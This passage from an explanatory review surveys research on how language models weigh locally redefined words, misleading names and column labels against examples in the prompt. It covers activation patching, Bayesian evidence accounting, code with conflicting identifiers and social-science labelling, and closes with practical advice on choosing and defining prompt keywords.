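| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Patching all three words restored nearly the whole margin, with recovery between 0.92 and 1.06. This is unsurprising in the earliest layers, because the two prompts differ only in the defined word. Replacing both of its activations before the first layer would turn one prompt into the other.

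At the layers in the table, patching these two activations was no longer enough, because some of the information about the defined word had moved to "big", which then needed patching too. In 83 to 100 percent of random splits, patching all three words also beat patching the best pair on items Wang had not used to choose the layer, although the advantage was less certain for the two instruction-tuned models.

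Patching the defined word in only one place often made the margin worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching it only in the definition gave a recovery of −2.46. At such an early layer, the model in effect receives a definition of "label" followed by a question about "small".

### Why suppressing the old meaning is not enough

The last column of the table comes from a control. Wang patched the defined word correctly in both places, but took the target word's activation from a different item, such as one that defines a word as "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 tests and averaged below zero in every model.

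Changes in the scores of the two answers show why. These are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Model | Source of the target's activation | Change in target's score | Change in rival's score | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same item | −1.39 | −3.13 | +1.74 |
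| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Another item | −12.79 | −5.34 | −7.45 |

The activation from another item lowered the rival's score more than the correct activation did, but the margin still shrank because the target's score fell more than the rival's. Weakening the old meaning therefore helps only if the model keeps the new one. If a model stopped associating SORT with ascending order but also lost the link between SORT and reversing, it would still fail the task.

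Wang acknowledges that the control has a weakness. The other item usually had a different target, so the patched activation probably carried the wrong word. The model may have processed the prompt as though it defined "small" as "cold", which would make "big" less likely. An activation from a prompt that defines a different word as "big" would make a better control.

The separate scores are also hard to interpret because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If every word's score fell by 5, no probability would change. The fall of 3.72 in the rival's score may therefore be partly a shift shared by all words, which would not affect the margin.

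The patching experiment was much narrower than the first, covering five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and using only antonyms in the game-rule prompt. Wang also restricted it to single-token words and to items on which the model had shown interference. Antonyms are the one kind of redefinition for which association strength did not predict interference, so the experiment cannot explain why stronger associations cause more interference in other kinds. It also tested definitions of single words, and a model may handle a procedure such as reversing a list differently.

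### The same conflict in program code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study names and comments that contradict the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. A simplified example looks like this:

| Version | Word in the name or comment | Test in the code | Result for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | even | `n % 2 == 0` | True |
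| Changed wording | odd | `n % 2 == 0` | True |
| Changed code | even | `n % 2 == 1` | False |

The researchers asked four models to predict what each function would return. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Matching | Changed wording | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
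| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

A conflict lowered accuracy by an average of 39.7 points. This probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers kept only functions on which the conflict had misled at least one of these four models. They also tested no neutral names, so they could not separate the accuracy lost because a familiar name was missing from the accuracy lost because of the conflict. But many of the wrong predictions matched what the misleading name or comment suggested. Such predictions made up to 49 percent of all answers in one condition.

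The researchers then patched activations between the matching and conflicting versions, in both directions. They looked for the layer where each part of the prompt most affected the prediction. The models had 28 or 32 layers.

| Part of the prompt | Typical layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or number | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens after it | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

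The first and last rows are close to what we would expect for any prompt, because replacing the changed token early is almost the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the last token late is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle row is more informative. It shows that information about the conflict passed through very few tokens between the two, with a median of one per test. In an example where "odd" replaced "even", one such token was the `0` in the code's own test. The `0` was the same in both versions, but its activation had picked up information from the misleading word, much as the activation of "big" did in the antonym prompts.

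The 0.52 may overestimate the typical effect, because Abdelsalam and colleagues took the best layer for each token and left out tokens with recovery below 0.3. Their method also locates the information but does not identify which parts of the model move it from one token to another.

The same models were misled when they wrote tests for the functions, and the share of correct checks fell by 18.5 to 43.9 points. Up to 15 percent of the checks passed without exposing the conflict because they used inputs for which the code and the misleading wording implied the same result. Patching also revealed information about the conflict in the part of a test that the model had already written, and this information could affect the expected value that the model wrote next.

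### Old and new meanings side by side

A model's activations can reflect both the old meaning and the new one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring and filled Llama-3.1-8B's prompt with pairs of neighbors from it, without describing the ring.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each day and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The days still formed a circle in their usual order in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough pairs in the prompt, the model was still good at naming a day's new neighbors, so a strong trace of the old meaning did not prevent the right answer, as with "doctor" and "forest".

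Unrelated words changed more completely. In another ring, the model's activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the new ring.

A new meaning can also be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They placed unrelated words on a grid and showed the models a long random walk from word to neighboring word. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, and the models could usually continue the walk with a valid next word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their activations reflected the grid just as well.

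In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and had to apply it to a new word. They got at most about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75 percent, so trouble learning the rule does not fully explain the failures.

Lepori and colleagues found a similar problem in reasoning models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open models when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored near the maximum once the prompt stated the coordinates.

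The words in these grids had no competing positions from pretraining, so the failures did not come from an old meaning overriding the new one. They show that a local meaning can also fail when a model works out a word's role in the prompt but does not use that role when it answers.

### A familiar procedure with a correction

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) examined the inside of a model as it followed a changed procedure for addition. They gave models equations such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. The answer that fits the pattern is 7, one more than the usual sum.

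All six models in the study learned the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that two Llama models never followed false sums after 12 examples. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues' prompts contained only equations, while Chen and colleagues presented their false sums as examples to refer to. The models and the size of the error also differed.

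Ye and colleagues examined Gemma-2 9B in more detail. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect from one part of a model to another. The parts they studied were attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Their results suggest this sequence:

1. Earlier layers work out the ordinary sum.
2. At the answer to each example, some heads register that the answer is not the ordinary sum.
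3. At the final equals sign, other heads in late layers use this information to add 1.

Six heads were responsible for most of the last step. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the false pattern 86 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of those six heads with their output from a prompt of true equations, the model always gave the ordinary sum. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The six heads also had different roles. For example, one raised the score of the ordinary sum plus one, while another lowered the score of the ordinary sum.

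The model therefore seems to have kept its usual procedure and corrected the result, rather than replacing addition with a new operation. This approach can fail when the correction depends on the numbers. Ye and colleagues tested this with addition in base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9. Depending on the sum, the ordinary base-10 answer needs no change, a change to its last digit or a change to both digits. They gave the model 100 prompts of each type, each with 32 examples.

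| Change needed | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Prompts where the model changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| Last digit | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |

When the ordinary answer needed to change, the model usually kept it. With the same six heads disabled, the model corrected none of the ordinary answers, so those heads made the corrections that did occur.

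Ye and colleagues do not claim that models handle all new procedures this way, and the heads they found do not fully account for the model's behavior. A correction is practical only when the new procedure is close to the old one. Adding 1 to an ordinary sum is easy, but if a prompt defines SORT as reversing a list, putting the list in ascending order first loses the original sequence that the model needs to reverse.

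## How many examples it takes to outweigh a name

After eight examples of false addition, two of the models that Ye and colleagues tested almost always gave the false sum. But 32 examples of base-8 addition were not enough for Gemma-2 9B. One account of in-context learning explains such differences by the evidence in the prompt. In this account, the model learned many tasks in pretraining and uses the prompt to infer which one the user wants. A familiar word is evidence for the task it usually names, and an example is evidence for any task that would produce it.

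### Weighing one task against another

Researchers call this account Bayesian because it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose there are two candidates, the intended task and a rival that the wording suggests. The model's log-odds for the intended task are then:

```
log odds = log [P(intended) / P(rival)]
         + log [P(wording | intended) / P(wording | rival)]
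         + the sum, over all examples, of
           log [P(example | intended) / P(example | rival)]
```

The bar means "given". The first term compares how likely each task is before the model reads the prompt. The second is how much better the wording fits one task than the other, and the sum adds a term for each example. If the total is positive, the intended task is more probable.

In an invented case, the two tasks start out equally likely, the wording favors the wrong task 200 to 1, and each example favors the right one 4 to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so each example multiplies the odds of the right task by 4.

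| Examples | Odds, right task to wrong task | Probability of the right task (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 200 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 to 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 to 200 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 to 200 | 24 |
| 4 | 256 to 200 | 56 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 200 | 84 |
| 6 | 4,096 to 200 | 95 |

The right task becomes more probable than the one the name suggests only after the fourth example. Its probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the first few examples could seem to have no effect before the model's answer changes abruptly.

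The number of examples needed depends heavily on how strongly each one favors the right task. If each favored it only 1.5 to 1, it would take 14 to outweigh the same wording. An example that fits both tasks equally well, such as the earlier list that came out the same whether sorted or reversed, adds nothing. The account also fits the flipped-label results, since "foo" and "bar" favor neither answer and so the examples have nothing to outweigh.

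In real models, later examples may count for less than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it picked up a persona from up to 128 example answers. In this formula, total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. If total evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, the wrong task in the invented case would stay ahead until the fifteenth example.

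### A word never paired with the intended task

In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", as in "please revert with the numbers", while in programming it means "undo". The word may appear often in a model's pretraining data without ever being used to ask for a reply. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, call such an instruction unsupported and ask whether examples can still make its meaning clear.

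In the simple formula, examples cannot outweigh a name if the probability of the wording given the intended task is exactly zero. The odds then start at zero, and multiplying them by 4 any number of times leaves them at zero. A user could show the model a thousand emails with suitable replies, and the model would still assign zero probability to "revert" meaning "reply".

Tong and colleagues therefore assume finite odds in place of the zero, and these odds do not depend on the number of examples. They reason that a neural network turns a word into a list of numbers and can calculate a score from any such list, including one that pretraining never paired with the task. It does not look up how often the word and the task occurred together. They get a score for the unfamiliar instruction by extending the scores of a familiar one along a smooth path between the two.

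Under that assumption, the evidence from useful examples keeps growing while the penalty from the odd word stays fixed, so the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty. The probability of the wrong tasks then shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as with a familiar instruction. "Revert" would need only a fixed number of extra examples.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Any fixed, finite penalty would lead to the same conclusion, whether or not the smooth path is realistic. The result also describes an ideal Bayesian predictor. A real model's error also includes a term for how far the model departs from that ideal, and more examples may not reduce that term.

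The researchers measured this second term in small transformers trained on arithmetic that wraps around at 17, a task for which they could calculate the ideal answer exactly. When the new instruction was close to a familiar one, the largest gap between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones averaged 0.06 to 0.13. When the new instruction was four times as far away as familiar instructions typically are from each other, the gap was 0.53 with one example and 0.56 with 64. The result therefore guarantees little about what a real model will do with very unfamiliar instructions.

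### One odd word or a different one each time

A company might label every record in a prompt "Atlas", its private name for routing customer requests. Tong and colleagues count this label as one piece of evidence, however often it appears, because somebody chose it only once. A prompt that combines records from several companies might instead use `triage_acme` in one example and `route_7G` in the next. Each of these labels can separately suggest a wrong task, so the total misleading evidence grows with the number of examples.

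Suppose each example favors the right task 4 to 1. Four examples are then enough to outweigh a single word that favors the wrong task 200 to 1. But if every example comes with its own odd word that favors the wrong task 5 to 1, each pair favors the wrong task 5 to 4, and adding more pairs makes the odds worse. If each odd word favored the wrong task only 3 to 1, adding pairs would shift the odds toward the right task, but slowly.

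Tong and colleagues looked for this difference in Qwen3-235B-A22B and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 1 to 50 solved examples, then asked for a sum whose answer was always 1345. The example answers were always correct sums, but the sign between the numbers varied.

| Sign in the examples | Probability of the correct digits |
|---|---|
| + every time | High and stable |
| × every time | Unstable at first, then recovers as examples accumulate |
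| ×, / or − at random | Low and irregular, with large jumps even after many examples |

The pattern agrees with the theory, but a simpler explanation is that the model has only one new meaning to learn when the sign is always ×, while three signs give it three to learn, with about a third of the examples for each. The test also used a single question and tracked the probabilities of its digits, so it does not show how often the models would answer correctly in general. The researchers acknowledge that no one can check whether pretraining ever paired × with addition, because the training data are not public. They also did not test "revert" itself.

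They did test whether models count a repeated instruction only once, again with small transformers. Every example fitted three different tasks, so only the instructions could identify the right one. Models trained on prompts that mixed copied and new instructions responded to the number of different instructions, but showed no detectable response to the number of copies. However, each new instruction shifted their log-odds by only about 0.0003, although it carried about 1.3 units of evidence.

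### Examples that separate the candidate tasks

The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules, since each city is both the capital and the largest city. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the largest-city rule. Tong and colleagues tested this difference between ambiguous and identifying examples by asking the Qwen3 models to match a country with a sport. Ambiguous examples could fit several rules, while identifying examples used a distinctive national sport. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

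| Examples in the prompt | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 15.1 | 41.0 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 55.9 |

For both models, two identifying examples did at least as well as eight ambiguous ones. Identifying examples also did better when the task was to match a company with a person, such as its founder. Each kind of example came from a pool of only ten, so some of the difference may come from the particular countries and companies used.

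### Column names against contradicting data

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how models weigh names against examples when predicting numbers. Their prompts contained rows of data with named columns, and the model had to predict one value for a new row. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning. All five were at least a generation behind the strongest models of December 2026.

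The researchers built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One task was to predict how far a beam bends under a load. Doubling the beam's width halves the bending, while doubling its depth cuts it to an eighth. In the first experiment, width and depth were equal in every example, so only the names indicated which column had which role.

To see which roles a model had assumed, the researchers compared its predictions for two inputs with their values exchanged, such as a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep and one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. According to the formula, the first bends a quarter as much as the second. The relation score is:

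```
score = log(ratio of the two predictions) / log(ratio from the formula)
```

| Predicted bending, first beam ÷ second | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1 | Follows the names |
| 1/2 | +0.5 | Partly follows the names |
| 1 | 0 | Treats the columns alike |
| 4 | −1 | Follows the names as if exchanged |

The models relied heavily on the names. Their median score was positive on all 25 tasks and became negative on all 25 when the researchers swapped the two names. The median was close to zero when neutral descriptions replaced the names.

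In the next experiment, Ma and colleagues used 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five examples with rows that contradicted the names. Each of these rows had two unequal inputs and the answer the formula would give with the inputs swapped. The table shows median scores for all five models together.

| Contradicting examples, out of five | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
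| 1 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| 4 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.858 | −0.24 |

Five contradicting examples moved the score to −0.858 without names but only to −0.24 with them. Without names, about 2.4 examples would have moved the score to −0.24.

The researchers summarize the effect of the names as a weight:

```
weight = (score with names - score without) / (1 - score without)
```

A weight of 0 means the names made no difference, and a weight of 1 means the model followed them regardless of the examples. With five contradicting examples, the weight was (−0.24 + 0.858) / (1 + 0.858), or about 0.33. The average over one to five contradicting examples was 0.43.

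The weight varied widely between the tasks in this average. It was 0.17 for a formula about bending and twisting in a shaft, 0.29 for the beam, 0.87 for radioactive decay and 1.00 for the shear strength of soil. On the soil task, the median score stayed at +1.00 even when all five examples contradicted the names, whereas it was −0.97 with the same examples and no names. Wang's link between strong associations and interference might explain these differences, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how strongly the models associated each name with its formula.

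A model that followed the names was not necessarily wrong, because the prompts did not redefine "width" or "depth". A person who saw five rows that contradicted a well-known formula might suspect faulty data. The weight therefore measures how much a model relied on the names, not how often it was wrong. In a task with a local definition, by contrast, the prompt specifies which meaning is correct.

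### How well the Bayesian account fits

Ma and colleagues also ran the 12 tasks with 20 examples, varying the number that contradicted the names from 0 to 20. They then fitted a Bayesian formula to the scores. The names set the starting odds that the roles are exchanged, and each contradicting example multiplies those odds by the same amount, whether or not the prompt includes names. The table gives typical fitted values and each model's weight from the five-example test.

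| Model | Weight of the names | Starting probability of the names' roles | Multiplier per contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

These values allow a rough estimate of how many examples outweigh a name. For Gemini 3 Flash, a starting probability of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 to 1 in favor of the name's usual meaning. Each example reduces those odds by a factor of 1.52, so six examples reduce them by a factor of about 12.3, just enough to outweigh the name. The same calculation gives eight examples for Claude Opus 4.5, five for Qwen3.5-397B and four for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 estimate matches the five-example test, where the model's score turned negative at the fourth contradicting example. The other estimates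 are less certain because they combine medians from 12 different tasks.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to prompts with at most five contradicting examples, then used it to predict the weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. The predicted and actual weights correlated at 0.87 or higher for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2. This is a lenient test, since each correlation uses only four points and both sets of weights mostly fall as contradictions increase. Predictions for individual tasks were less accurate, with typical errors of 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from −1 to +1.

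A stricter test is whether each contradicting example has the same effect with names as without, as it should if names change only the starting odds. The same four models showed no clear difference, but only the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were precise enough to rule out a large one. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fit this account, since each contradicting example had about 2.2 times as much effect on it with names as without. A general test of fit still did not reject the formula for DeepSeek-V3.2, so passing that test is not strong evidence that the formula fits the other models.

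This formula weights every example equally, but in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, later examples counted for less. The two results need not conflict, since the tasks differed and one study used at most 20 examples while the other used up to 128. But they lead to different predictions for long prompts.

These results do not show that a model calculates odds internally. Ye and colleagues found components in Gemma-2 9B that corrected the ordinary sum, and a correction that grew stronger with each example could produce a similar curve. The experiments with names and signs also gave the models no local definition, so they do not show how many examples would have the same effect as a sentence such as "SORT means reverse the list".

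### How much accurate names help

Ma and colleagues tested the same five models on 20 real datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, and bus and bicycle use. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With five examples, the median R² was 0.003 without names and 0.346 with them. Accurate names improved the score in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset.

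The researchers then changed the names or the numbers to find out what caused the gain.

| Column names, with five examples | Change in R² compared with no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.343 |
| Correct, but with every column's values rescaled | +0.234 |
| From the same dataset, but on the wrong columns | +0.046 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Names helped mainly when they were on the right columns. They still helped after the researchers multiplied or divided each column by an undisclosed factor of 5 to 32, so the models were relying on more than the typical size of each quantity. A general instruction to treat the names as informative raised R² by only another 0.014.

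If the prompt without names serves as the neutral version, the familiarity loss is 0.343. The conflict loss is only 0.063 for names from an unrelated field, and names on the wrong columns do no harm overall. Misleading names did much more damage in program code. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can use the numbers in a column to recognize a wrong name and disregard it. For example, a column called "hour" that contains 4,000 is clearly not the time of day.

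The benefit of correct names shrank to 0.04 with 100 examples, as the Bayesian account predicts, because the examples supplied most of the same information. With only a few examples, the names made up for a good deal of missing data. The study's three best supervised machine learning models, which did not use the column names, had a median R² of 0.227 with ten examples, lower than the language models achieved with five examples and accurate names.

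The models that gave more weight to names were also more accurate when the names were right. In the textbook tasks with 20 examples and no contradictions, Gemini 3 Flash's total error was 17 percent of the sum of the true values, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 46 percent.

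## Choosing and defining words in a prompt

People who write prompts can often avoid interference by choosing different command words. Few experiments have compared different command words on the same task, so most advice about wording has to be inferred from experiments that tested something else.

### One prompt rewritten three ways

In the earlier list task, SORT meant reversing a list and DROP meant appending 0. These three versions use the same operations, and the correct answer to each is [3, 1, 4, 0].

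```
Fitting keywords
  REVERSE: reverse the list.
  PAD: append 0 to the list.
  Apply REVERSE, then PAD, to [4, 1, 3].

Neutral keywords
  BLICK: reverse the list.
  ZORP: append 0 to the list.
  Apply BLICK, then ZORP, to [4, 1, 3].

Old words with definitions and examples
  SORT: reverse the list. Example: [2, 5, 3] becomes [3, 5, 2].
  DROP: append 0 to the list. Example: [2, 5, 3] becomes [2, 5, 3, 0].
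  Apply SORT, then DROP, to [4, 1, 3].
```

The evidence best supports using keywords whose usual meanings fit the definitions in the prompt. In the Blocksworld puzzles, QwQ-32B did far better with the usual names than with nonsense words or roughly opposite ones, although it probably knew the puzzle already. A word that nearly fits can still mislead. "Pad" often means adding items until a list reaches a set length, so a model told to use it for adding one zero might add more. This risk is an inference, since the Blocksworld test did not include words that nearly fit.

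The main evidence for neutral keywords is from the programs with swapped operators, where most models did far better with rare symbols than with familiar symbols given new meanings. Applying that result to BLICK and SORT is also an inference. The choice of neutral word matters too, since QwQ-32B did much better with random strings than with nonsense words.

Sometimes a prompt has to keep the old words, for example because a contract or a company's records already use them. The strongest recent models can follow a simple redefinition almost every time. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three models the Redefine task, on which larger models had once done worse than smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 percent of items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 percent. Each item is one short question, so the scores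 do not measure how well the models would follow redefined commands through a long procedure. Rewording the definition may not help much, since none of the four framings in Wang's experiment removed the interference.

### Examples that match the definition

A more direct test of adding examples to the old words used labels instead of commands. Social scientists often ask language models to sort texts into categories defined in a codebook. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved each definition to a different category name, so the definition of a rally might appear under "march". The table shows the average results over ten such rearrangements when Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an old open model, labelled 1,000 texts of each kind.

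| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition (percent) | Gave the original label (percent) | Other or invalid answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Party platforms | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |

Random guessing among eight categories would match the new definition 12.5 percent of the time, so the model followed the definitions no more often than chance on the protest reports. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on 200 texts of each kind, followed them 24.5 percent of the time on the first two sets and never on the third.

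The researchers then added 8 to 20 labelled examples to each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the text being labelled. They scored the answers with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new definitions when the examples kept their original labels, and 0.49 to 0.70 when the examples were relabelled to match. It scored 0.55 to 0.77 with the original codebook and labels, so matching examples recovered most of its ordinary performance.

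The gain is larger than it would be from adding examples to a prompt that had none, because the low starting score partly reflects examples that contradicted the definitions. The model may also have copied labels from similar texts. With the original labels, a simple program that chose the most common label among the examples achieved 74 to 93 percent of Mistral's gain from examples on two of the three sets. Examples of commands may help less than examples of labels, because the model has to work out a rule and cannot reverse [4, 1, 3] by copying [3, 5, 2] from an example.

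Definitions that stay closer to a word's ordinary use do affect the labels a model assigns. Scholars have competing definitions of some concepts, such as hate speech and terrorism. Mamaev and Vergani (2026) compared competing definitions of the same concept in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. Across six concepts and three models, switching definitions always changed more labels on average than paraphrasing one of them.

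### Later sentences that undo a definition

A definition can also lose its effect because of what follows it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 ordered pairs made from 30 common words. One prompt might tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the definition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 percent and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

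The researchers then added a sentence, without comment, between the definition and the unfinished sentence. The added sentence's effect depended on how it related to the definition. The table illustrates the four relations with short invented sentences.

| Relation to "letter means mouse" | Added sentence | What the sentence suggests | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" names the animal | Almost none |
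| Contradicting | The mouse came in the post. | "Mouse" names the thing people mail | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Competing | The mouse eats crumbs. | "Mouse" still names the animal | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Compatible | The letter came in the post. | "Letter" keeps its usual meaning too | "Letter" becomes less likely but stays ahead |

In both reversals, the added sentence contained the word that became more likely, so the model may partly have been repeating a recent word. Repetition cannot fully explain the reversals, because the compatible sentence also contained "letter" but made that word less likely. The same sentences also had little effect when the prompt had no definition.

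Some reversals were acceptable. The definition told the model how to interpret "letter" but did not forbid calling a mouse a mouse, so "mouse" was always an acceptable completion. The overall pattern was similar when an alternative prompt told the model to change only how it read the words, not how it used them.

If a prompt defines SORT as reversing a list, a later request to "sort the names alphabetically" would be compatible, and a request to "reverse the names" would be competing. The cautious choice is to use SORT only in its new sense and to use no other word for reversing. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested one older model on single words, so this advice about commands is an inference from their results.

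### Instructions against repeated examples

Earlier replies in a conversation can also outweigh an instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction followed by 1 to 50 replies that broke it. In one conversation, the user asked the model to answer every question with "USA", but the researchers had written "EU" as each of its earlier replies. They then recorded the model's answer to a new question.

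Some instructions required a fixed phrase, as in this example, and others required a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged across the different numbers of contrary replies.

| Model | Fixed phrase (percent) | Full response (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
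| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of all 13 | 27 | 43 |

Most models did better with full responses than with single words, seemingly because the full responses were varied. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction only 17 percent of the time when it had to classify each question with a single word. When it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic, it followed the instruction 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but Llama 3.3 70B did better with single words.

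The content of an instruction affected whether some models followed it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of instructions to repeat a true or helpful statement, such as "The earth is round", but only 6 percent of those to repeat its opposite. Reasoning helped both models tested with it, raising GPT-5.2 from 57 to 92 percent on full responses and Hermes-4 70B from 4 to 60 percent.

Hermes sometimes reasoned that the user must have wanted French, since the earlier replies were all in French. This is a reasonable guess, because the user had accepted 43 French translations without complaint, but the test counts it as a failure. In a smaller test, six models were told that the earlier replies had been written for them, which removed some of this ambiguity. Five followed the instruction more often, including Gemma-3 12B, which rose from 14 to 54 percent. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 100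 to 52 percent, and the average gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

These results suggest checking old replies and examples when adding a definition to an existing conversation, although none of these instructions redefined a word. If a model has already sorted ten lists in ascending order, those ten examples conflict with a new line that defines SORT as reversing. Removing or correcting the examples is probably safer than adding a warning. Similarly, a warning about misleading identifiers helped less than replacing the names beforehand.

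### Errors that better prompts did not correct

Some errors persist even when the prompt includes a suitable definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to label messages from five datasets as toxic, hateful or offensive. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, all now several generations old. All nine first labelled the messages without a definition. The researchers then added the dataset's definition, a few examples, or both, and also tried software that searches for a better prompt.

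These changes corrected 34.8 percent of the initial errors. Prompts corrected about half of the errors where the model had rated its confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100, but only 20.8 percent of those with ratings above 90. Supplying the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 percent, partly because it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

The 34.8 percent may understate what good prompts can do, because the average may include three prompts from the study's separate test of wrong definitions. The number of cases listed for every model is a multiple of eight, which suggests an average over eight prompts, but the study describes only five with suitable definitions or examples. The small gain in accuracy does not depend on this average.

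Some of the remaining errors may arise because people also disagree about what is toxic. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of codebooks, proposes criteria for when to reword a definition. Under these criteria, if the model fails to apply a clear rule in the codebook, researchers should record the error and keep the wording. They should revise the codebook only when its written rules have a recurring defect that can be repaired.

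Casanova and colleagues tested wrong definitions by giving models a definition from another dataset. The models responded to the wording, labeling fewer messages when given narrow definitions of hate speech and more when given broad definitions of toxicity. But their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent whichever definition they received, so a high confidence rating doesn't show that the prompt contains the right definition.

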